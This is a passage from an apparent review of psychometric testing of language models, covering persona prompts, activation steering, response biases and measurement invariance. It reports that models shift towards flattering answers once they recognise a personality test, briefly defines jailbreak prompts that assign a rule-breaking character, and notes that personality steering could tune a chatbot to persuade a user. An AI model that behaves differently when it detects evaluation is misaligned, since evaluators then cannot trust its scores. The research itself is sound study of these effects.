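| Flan-PaLM 8B | instruction-tuned | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
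| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, mattered more than size. Every base model failed, including one with 70 billion parameters, but an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion gave reliable answers. Among the tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why a study needs both kinds of validity. Its two extraversion scores agreed well, but its scores for different traits also correlated at 0.55 on average, so the tests separated the traits poorly.

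The large tuned models also reproduced many relationships known from research on people. For example, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement at 0.74 in Flan-PaLM 540B, and openness correlated with creative self-image at 0.59 to 0.84 across the larger tuned PaLM and Llama 2 models.

Next they tried to set the scores, in an experiment much like the shy and bold chats. They collected 104 adjectives that mark the two ends of each trait, including "timid" and "bold", and combined them with qualifiers to make nine levels. Level 9 of extraversion describes the respondent as extremely talkative, extremely bold and so on, while level 4 is "a bit silent, a bit timid". Each model took the IPIP-NEO 2,250 times, once for each combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies.

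In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, a change of 3.91 out of a possible 4. Scores for traits the prompt did not mention changed much less. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 540B's and GPT-4o's scores still shifted by about 2.5 points or more on average for each trait, but Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52.

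All these results compare questionnaires with prompts or with other questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues added a writing task. The largest model in each of four families wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts, and software built to estimate personality from people's posts scored the text. Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, well above the 0.38 reported for people. The prompts therefore do more than change which number a model picks. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, also found effects outside questionnaires, with lower benchmark scores for both safety and ability when they shaped models to be less conscientious. (The same control could let someone tune a chatbot to persuade a particular user, a hazard taken up in the section on human agency.)

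It is tempting to read the 0.67 as proof that the questionnaire detects a personality which then shows in the writing. Serapio-García and colleagues come close to this when they say that the test answers capture latent personality levels. But the same adjectives stood in front of both tasks. If two measures have nothing in common except the prompt, their correlation should be roughly the product of each one's correlation with the prompt. In Flan-PaLM 540B the requested level correlated at about 0.96 with the questionnaire score and at 0.68 with the text score, and

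$$0.96 \times 0.68 \approx 0.65.$$

The comparison is rough because the 0.67 is an average over four models and includes prompts aimed at other traits. Still, the prompt alone could account for nearly all of the agreement. To show that the questionnaire adds information beyond the prompt, researchers would need to hold the prompt's level fixed and check whether the remaining differences in test scores predict differences in the writing.

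### Why the personas say little about the default model

Suppose that a model without any persona would score $a$ on one extraversion test and $b$ on another. Persona $j$ shifts the first score by $u_j$ and the second by $v_j$, so that

$$A_j = a + u_j, \qquad B_j = b + v_j.$$

Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, and therefore

$$\mathrm{corr}(A, B) = \mathrm{corr}(u, v).$$

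The model's own scores, $a$ and $b$, have dropped out. The tests could therefore correlate at 0.90 whether the default model is very extraverted, very introverted or different each time it is tested. The same holds for alpha and for the relationships with creativity or aggression, since they all depend on how scores vary across personas. Orderly results across 1,250 personas would show that the model can reproduce which habits go together in people, which is a real accomplishment, but they would not show what the model is like without an assigned persona.

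The biographies make the problem worse, because several of them describe personality outright. One includes the sentence "I'm usually very shy", another "I'm a happy person" and another "People notice how organized I am". A model that follows the shy biography will give low answers to many extraversion items on both inventories, and the resulting correlations will look like those in human data. These correlations come from the sentence about shyness and the model's knowledge of what shy people are like.

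The sample also has fewer than 1,250 independent respondents, since each biography appears 25 times with different wording around it. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that these duplicated personas lack the random individual variation that factor analysis needs, and partly for that reason they left factor analysis out of their main results. In an exploratory run, over 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

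Serapio-García and colleagues usually claim only that large tuned models can emulate personality in a reliable and controllable way, and their evidence for that is strong. This is enough for a researcher who wants simulated participants. A claim about a model's default personality needs different data: many runs without a persona, in varied situations, from enough models to show that they differ more from each other than each one varies across its own runs.

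### Looking for traits inside the network

While a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A trait such as extraversion might correspond to a direction in that space, so that shifting the activations along it makes the output more or less extraverted. Finding such a direction would provide evidence about the inner-cause reading that no questionnaire can provide.

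Researchers at Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works. The input is a plain-language description of a trait. From that, an automated procedure produces responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and subtracts the average activations of the two groups:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

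A researcher can measure how far a conversation's activations lie along $v$. They can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text, which is called *steering*. A negative multiple suppresses the trait. A later study applied the method to the Big Five, with one vector for each end of each trait.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looks for directions in a model's activations that match questionnaire scores. The scores came from Llama 3.3 70B, which answered a 50-item Big Five test in the character of 406 figures from films, books and other media. Because the model answered in character, a direction found this way would locate its representation of an extraverted person, which may or may not be active when the model isn't playing a character.

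Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) do compare the characters with the default in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. After another language model discarded out-of-character answers, they averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. Four to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The most important direction had bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other, and it was very similar in all three models.

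The default assistant lay almost at the end of this direction, beyond nearly every role, but much nearer the middle of the others. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the assistant's end of the main direction included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", while the opposite end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". They then defined the *assistant axis* as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all fully played roles.

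Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally gave its real name and called itself a language model. After being steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This is better evidence of a cause than any correlation between questionnaires, because the experimenters got a different character by changing the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same.

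The inner cause that Lu and colleagues found is also closely tied to role play. They took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer base models, which had never been trained to be assistants. When the text began "I would describe myself as", steering towards the assistant's end produced more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Post-training seems to have built the assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the model had already learned to imitate. If so, the default assistant is a role with an identifiable place in the network, and the inner-cause and role-play readings are partly compatible.

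Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long, with no system prompt for the model under test. During coding and writing help, the model's activations stayed close to the assistant's usual range. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although nobody had asked for a new character. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the activations' position. A questionnaire given in a fresh chat may therefore not describe the character that a distressed user meets ten turns later. If the unit being measured is "the model with its default instructions", its definition also needs to specify the kind of conversation.

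This research suggests that a tester who could read the activations in the shy and bold chats would find the two conversations at different points along some direction related to sociability. The physical cause of the shyness would be in the current state of one conversation, and the weights would define the space that contains both points.

The directions need validating just as questionnaires do. People choose their names, usually after inspecting examples, and language models judge which answers count as in character. Roles at similar positions along a direction can also lead to very different behavior. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Steering Llama and Gemma far enough from the assistant made them write mystical, theatrical prose, which doesn't correspond to a low score on a trait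 like conscientiousness.

Reading activations also requires access to the model's weights, which Lu and colleagues had because the developers of the three models they studied publish them. Outside testers can observe only the answers and behaviour of the closed models behind most popular chatbots.

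## Consistency of answers and response biases

A tester who can see only a model's answers has to judge from them whether a score reflects the model or the testing procedure. Testers usually begin by checking the answers for consistency, of which there are four kinds.

| Consistency across… | What the tester changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| repeated runs | nothing | spread of the scores |
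| items of one scale | the statement | Cronbach's alpha |
| wordings and answer orders | the phrasing, or the order of the options | shift in the average answer |
| languages | the language of the test | difference between translations |

A model can pass a check for consistency across repeated runs even if its answers don't depend on what the items say. For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and five models answered every item with the same number. A model that does this would get the same score on every run, but it would also give the same response to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

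### Repeated runs

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave three OpenAI models the Big Five Inventory 20 times each. The table shows average scores on the five-point scale, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
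| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

As with GPT-3, the scores vary far less from run to run than people differ from one another. The fairer comparison is with one person who takes the test again. If a human test has a standard deviation of 0.90 and a test–retest reliability of 0.85, one person's score typically moves by about

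$$0.90 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.35,$$

which is close to GPT-5's 0.37 for extraversion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, did retest both groups, and the models' scores varied significantly more than the people's.

Repeating a test has limited benefit because it averages out only the randomness of sampling, not the effects of wording or answer order, which are the same in every run. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis in which going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites an engineering test in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, so even that setting does not guarantee identical answers.

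### Agreement between items

The formula for Cronbach's alpha given earlier assumes items of equal variance. The general formula compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of items and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of item $j$ across respondents, after the tester flips the scores of reverse-keyed items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. A shared trait is only one possible reason for items to move together.

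*Acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is another response bias. Suppose a respondent answers 4 to "is talkative", "is outgoing, sociable", "is reserved" and "tends to be quiet". These contradictory answers average 3.0 once the last two are flipped. This is close to the human average of 3.18 for extraversion in the table above, so the respondent appears to have an ordinary personality. The first two items alone would have given a fairly extraverted score of 4.0, and the last two alone a fairly introverted 2.0.

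Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias with two formulas. Let $R_f$ be the average raw answer to the forward-keyed (ordinary) items, $R_r$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items before flipping, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Then

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - m,$$

where $\hat\theta$ estimates the trait and $\hat b$ the response bias. The respondent who always answers 4 has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. Someone who answers 4, 5, 2 and 1 to the same items has a trait estimate of 4.5 and no bias.

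The same reasoning can be used to test a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, $R_f$ and $R_r$ will correlate negatively, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items will agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. The correlation will be positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages will rise together. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the 56 models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81 and stayed positive after Meyer and colleagues removed the five models that never varied their answer. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Didenko and colleagues cite the result of this test as evidence that human questionnaires may not transfer to models.

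The effect of this bias on alpha depends on how the items are keyed. Suppose a group of models differs only in bias, and each answer also contains random noise with the same variance as the bias. On four forward-keyed items, their alpha is 0.80, which most psychologists would accept. If two of the four items are reverse-keyed, the bias raises two item scores and lowers the other two after reverse-scoring, and alpha falls to −1.33. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data from 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. The models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 where all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, but was around zero or negative on balanced scales.

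Serapio-García and colleagues had reported alphas above 0.90 for some large tuned models on the same 300 items, which are close to balanced. The two results are compatible because those alphas came from assigned personas, while Meyer and colleagues tested each model once, without a persona. Models can evidently answer both kinds of item coherently when a prompt assigns a persona, but the differences between models' default answers are mostly differences in bias.

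*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* reports that commercial models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, each show a distinct profile that recurs across tests. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, at least within one type of test, so a recurring profile may simply reflect that bias.

Not every profile is an artifact of response bias, though. Most of the 56 models were open-weight, and half of them had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2 tested in April and May 2026, had about half the average bias of the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48), though still well above the average person's 0.09. The GPT-5 scores in the table also cannot come from bias alone. The Big Five Inventory reverse-keys four of its nine conscientiousness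 items, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score only 3.2, and GPT-5 scored 4.69.

### Yes, no and the letter A

The bias in models differs from acquiescence, the human habit of agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites earlier survey research that estimates the size of this bias in people at around 10%. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for it by rewording two-option opinion questions to suggest the first option, and found no consistent human-like pattern. Braun considered the 176 questions used to test this bias too small a sample, tried 37,975 question variations, and found that the models leaned towards "no" in English.

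The problem persists in newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", including models trained to reason before answering. Meyer and colleagues also found biases in both directions. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction for this bias to every model, because the right correction for one would make another's score less accurate.

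Option labels and positions matter too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They put the answers in different orders, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and recorded the probability of each letter. If a model's choice depends only on content, every letter should come up equally often over all the orders. They defined *A-bias* as the departure from this,

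$$P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

with $k$ now the number of options. A model that always picks A on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial bias, the smallest models had the largest, and instruction tuning made little difference. Reversing "male" and "female" in the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

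*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested how the order of answer options affects a model's responses to opinion questions when it answers as members of different groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulated liberals averaged 0.48 with the options in their original order and 0.26 with the order reversed (after converting the answers back to the original scale). Simulated conservatives averaged 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the options therefore moved the average about five times as far as changing the respondent's politics did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the relative effect of order, because political differences in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged over many questions. But a shift of a fifth of the scale is enough to undermine a comparison between two studies that list their options differently.

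### Recognising the questionnaire

Balanced items can reveal that a respondent agrees with everything, but not that it agrees with "I am organized" and rejects "I am careless" because those answers make it look good. This is *social desirability bias*, and the GPT-5 row in the table looks much like it, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. In the formulas above, this bias raises $R_f$ and lowers $R_r$ for a desirable trait, so the trait estimate includes all of it.

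*Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes how Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues tested whether models give socially desirable answers to personality surveys. They gave models a 100-question Big Five survey one question at a time, 20 at a time, or all at once, and cleared the model's input between batches. Batch size should not affect answers that reflect a fixed trait, but the scores moved towards the desirable end as the batches grew, and the change began after about five questions. Salecha compares the shift to talking to an average person who is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. When the researchers told a model beforehand that it was taking a personality test, the shift appeared from the start.

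That last result suggests that recognising the test causes the shift, since a long input alone would not explain a shift at the first question. A single statement about parties could come from a novel, an email or a survey, but five such statements with rating scales look like a personality inventory, and the model computes its next token from all of that text. This kind of recognition does not require any wish to impress. The model's training data contains questionnaires and human answers that lean towards the desirable, and post-training has rewarded replies that people rate highly. Both make the attractive answer more probable once the text looks like a test. Eichstaedt offers a similar explanation, but he and Salecha have not traced the effect to a particular stage of training.

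*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* summarises earlier work on models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, in which the bias was larger in newer models. If that trend has continued, better models may have less of the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured and more social desirability bias, which their method counts as a trait. The second kind is more worrying for someone checking whether a model is safe to release, because the scores would look both coherent and reassuring.

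### Refusals and translations

Some models decline to answer some questions about themselves. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires with 777 questions in total. Without special instructions, the models gave valid answers to 70.12% of the questions on average, ranging from 49.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87.26% for Gemini 2.0. The missing answers are unlikely to be random, because a model that responds that an AI does not go to parties will skip the items about parties.

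Xie and colleagues then told each model that it was taking part in a psychological survey and should answer from its "genuine feelings and thoughts". The share of valid answers rose to 90.40%. This instruction distorted scores less than a "jailbreak" prompt, which assigns a rule-breaking character to get past a model's restrictions. The average deviations were 3.3% upwards and 2.1% downwards, compared with 9.8% and 6.9% for the jailbreak. But distortion can't be measured on items that a model refused without the instruction, because there is no earlier answer to compare. The instruction also identifies the questions as a psychological test, which is what triggered the desirable answers in Salecha's experiment. Using it to reduce refusals may therefore increase social desirability bias.

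The same study translated the questionnaires into seven other languages. In 43 of 112 subscales, scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. Some of the difference may come from the software translations, of which two researchers checked only samples. The training text probably also contributes, since writing in different languages expresses different norms about, for example, how bluntly to refuse a request.

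More encouragingly, when Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian, the models' absolute scores shifted but their ranking stayed roughly the same. The ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two chatbots, but comparing a model with human norms requires accurate absolute scores, which translation can change.

### How well the remedies work

Averaging over different answer orders removes the effect of position, but the result may contain little other information. A model that always picks A gives a 50/50 split on a shuffled yes-or-no question, which looks like a divided population. Testers should therefore also report how often an answer changes when the options swap places. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged this way, the base models' answers became almost uniformly random on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more,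 but even GPT-4, which best matched the census, was closer to the census answers than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions. Shuffling is still a better use of money than repetition. In one comparison that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 62.5% of the time when testers varied the order and 60.9% when they spent the same amount on extra runs.

Presenting each item in a new conversation gives the model less evidence that it is taking a test, and Salecha's results suggest that this reduces social desirability bias. Mentioning a personality test in the opening line would undo much of that benefit. Separate conversations also don't remove the models' tendency to give similar answers regardless of what an item says. Meyer and colleagues tried ten procedures, with and without earlier items in the input, and in all of them the models' apparent reliability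 fell steeply as the share of reverse-keyed items rose.

A forced-choice test asks which of two equally attractive statements describes the model more accurately, for example one about keeping promises and one about having a vivid imagination. The model can't look good by accepting both. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs and tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress produced a significant shift towards the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

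Forced choice reflected the assigned profiles less accurately, although the correlation with them mostly stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of that loss may be due to the design, since 30 comparisons provide fewer answers than 60 separate ratings. The experiment measured how far scores move when a model is asked to make a good impression, not how far they move in an ordinary test. A model may also favour the left or the right statement, so the positions of the statements need to be shuffled in forced-choice tests as well.

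Researchers reword test items to try to prevent models from reciting answers they saw in training. Salecha and colleagues found that rewording did not reduce social desirability bias, which is consistent with the idea that models respond to the kind of text rather than to exact sentences. Rewording can also introduce new errors. Wang and colleagues found that models answered reworded versions of the same items inconsistently, and Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which restoring the original wording made the least stable item more stable. Using several paraphrases helps estimate how much a score depends on phrasing, but their average is not necessarily more accurate than a score from the original wording.

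Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items exposes response bias more than any other available change, but many established questionnaires contain few or no reverse-keyed items. Writing new ones is slow because a statement and its opposite rarely measure exactly the same thing. Meyer and colleagues suggested a quicker alternative, leaving the statements alone and reversing the answer scale for half of them, but had not yet tested it.

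## Whether a test measures the same thing in models and people

Suppose a tester has removed every response bias, and a chatbot still scores 4.2 on extraversion where people average 3.2. To conclude that the chatbot is more extraverted than most people, the tester has to assume that the questionnaire works the same way for both. Psychologists call this property *measurement invariance*. They check for it when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new group of people, because an item can mean something different in another language or to another group.

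### The factor model

In the standard model of a questionnaire, each answer is partly an effect of the trait and partly noise. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build their critique of personality tests for AI on this equation:

$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is zero, by convention usually the average person.

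The psychometrician William Meredith gave the formal definition of invariance in 1993. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the answers and $g$ is the group a respondent belongs to, a test is invariant when

$$F(x \mid \xi, g) = F(x \mid \xi)$$

for all answers, trait levels and groups. In other words, once a researcher knows how extraverted a respondent is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change the predicted answers. The two groups may still differ in how extraverted they are.

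Few tests fully meet this condition, so psychologists check it in steps. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) lists four levels for comparing real and simulated respondents, each including those above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items load on which trait | the general outline of the trait |
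| Metric | the size of the loadings | how much respondents vary in the trait |
| Scalar | the intercepts | average scores |
| Residual | the error variances | the spread of raw scores |

The chatbot's 4.2 and the human 3.2 are averages, so comparing them requires scalar invariance. With equal loadings, the average gap on one item is

$$\bar X_{\text{model}} - \bar X_{\text{people}} = (\nu_{\text{model}} - \nu_{\text{people}}) + \lambda\,(\bar\xi_{\text{model}} - \bar\xi_{\text{people}}).$$

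Training a chatbot to sound upbeat may raise its intercept on "is full of energy" without changing anything else. The whole one-point gap could then come from a difference in intercepts.

Unequal loadings do more damage. Take an invented scale with two items, "is talkative" and "is quiet", and standardise all the variables to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In people the items load +0.7 and −0.7 on extraversion. In a model both load +0.5. The tester flips the sign of "is quiet" and averages the two, which gives a score $S$ of

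$$S_{\text{people}} = \frac{(0.7\xi + \varepsilon_1) - (-0.7\xi + \varepsilon_2)}{2} = 0.7\xi + \frac{\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2}{2},$$

$$S_{\text{model}} = \frac{(0.5\xi + \varepsilon_1) - (0.5\xi + \varepsilon_2)}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2}{2}.$$

The score correlates with the trait at about 0.81 in people, but in the model the trait cancels out and the score consists entirely of error. Over many runs the model's score averages zero, the same as the average person's, so a tester couldn't detect the problem from that number.

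### The first factor studies

The usual check is *confirmatory factor analysis*. A researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, estimates the rest, and measures how well the result reproduces the correlations in the data. A common index of fit, the CFI, is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a factor model no better than assuming that the items are unrelated. Psychologists usually want at least 0.95. To test invariance, the researcher then fits two groups together and checks whether forcing their loadings to be equal makes the fit much worse. This comparison is only useful if the factor model fits each group separately, and most studies of language models have had to stop before making it because the factor model didn't fit.

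*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with the 60-item BFI-2, an updated Big Five Inventory. Without personas, the models' answers varied too little for factor analysis, so each model answered as 100 fictional people, each described in a few short statements. The table shows the results when the input included the model's earlier answers.

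| Respondent | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Human answers also miss the 0.95 threshold in every column (the last human figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire). GPT-4's answers fit the simplest factor model about as well as human answers do. When the analysis includes facets, the narrower habits within a trait, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, the fit becomes much better for human answers and worse for GPT-4's. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data close to an acceptable fit, but the software found no solution for any of the language models.

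Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table (0.94) but the worst fit for the five traits together. Alpha measures reliability only if the items reflect one common factor, so the high value means little here. These results seem to conflict with the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for persona-prompted models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the PaLM models in that study may have been better at simulating people, or that its 300-item test was more reliable because it was longer.

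Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared responses from 365 people in the UK with about 400 from each of three GPT models. They varied the models' responses by drawing a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each one, without using personas. The questionnaires were the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

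Peereboom and colleagues could not run a factor analysis on GPT-4 Turbo's answers because it answered some items the same way every time. For the other two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the items on the dark-trait scale shared too little variance to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO, the human data fitted the expected structure only moderately well (a CFI of 0.75), but the GPT-3.5 analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 and the GPT-4 analysis never reached a solution. When the researchers searched for factors without specifying a structure in advance, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so it reflected how the items are scored more than what they describe.

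GPT-3.5's scores for sadistic cruelty and honesty-humility rose together (a correlation of +0.40, compared with −0.33 in people), which makes little sense if both scales measure what their names suggest. Its average cruelty score was significantly higher than people's, so a study that reported only averages would have reached a more alarming conclusion. GPT-4's correlations had the same sign as the human ones, so scale scores alone might have suggested that the questionnaires were valid for that model.

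### Whose differences the factors describe

The Big Five describe how people differ from one another, and one person's changing moods need not follow the same pattern. Peereboom and colleagues' data may resemble a record of one person's moods more than a survey of 400 people. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is an assumption. They argue that even a single individual should show the expected negative correlation between honesty and dark traits, but that doesn't follow, because a correlation across people need not hold within one person.

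The same doubt applies to a worked example in the 2026 position paper, in which Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 100 times at temperature 1. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variance in the answers that the trait accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Resampling one model therefore doesn't reproduce the structure of human differences, but this comparison can't establish whether the item would distinguish one model from another.

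Later studies built more varied samples. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, found that GPT-4's answers had promising, though imperfect, psychometric properties when it played people described in four or five random statements. When the personas consisted mostly of the demographics of real people, the properties were poor for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A likely reason is that a sentence about someone's habits carries information about how their answers go together, while an age and an occupation carry much less. (The earlier discussion of personas explains why this kind of structure says little about the model's default character.)

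In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) were able to run a formal invariance test. They had newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash, simulate real people from varying amounts of personal information. Their analysis treats test items as a network, with clusters of connected items in place of factors. On one Big Five inventory, Gemma reproduced the five expected clusters at every level of personal information. The other models often did so only after the researchers excluded some items.

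So configural invariance now looks achievable, at least for simulated people. Metric invariance was harder to achieve. On that inventory, no comparison between twins and people achieved it, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins. When an item has a stronger loading, the same difference in a trait changes the answer more, so simulated extraverts and introverts would differ more on that item than real ones do. On a second inventory, fewer than half the items differed, and every comparison achieved partial metric invariance. However, the human answers to that inventory did not separate cleanly into the Big Five either.

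Richer information also improved the twins' predictions of people's answers, but it did not make the loadings equal. Zhang and Ma therefore recommend treating the twins' scores as "model-specific proxy predictions", which may be useful but are not interchangeable with human measurements.

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two sets of loadings with *Tucker's congruence coefficient*,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \lambda'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \,\sum_i \lambda_i'^2}},$$

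where values of 0.95 or more conventionally count as equivalent. This can be misleading. If three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, the order is completely reversed, but $\varphi$ is still 0.97 because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, guarded against this by shuffling the items to find out how much congruence would appear by chance. They had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees. On a questionnaire about work engagement, the congruence of ten models was no better than chance.

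### Comparing many models with one another

Another way to get respondents who differ is to test many models once each. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being. They scored each questionnaire by the main way the models' answers to it differed, then looked for patterns across all 45. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and 32 of the questionnaires had correlations with it above 0.50 in absolute value.

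Plisiecki and colleagues call this the "Pinocchio dimension". Models at the high end tended to agree with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the low end tended to give more socially desirable answers. The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe experiences without claiming them as its own. A score built from the items on which this instruction most reduced disagreement between models correlated with the dimension at 0.86.

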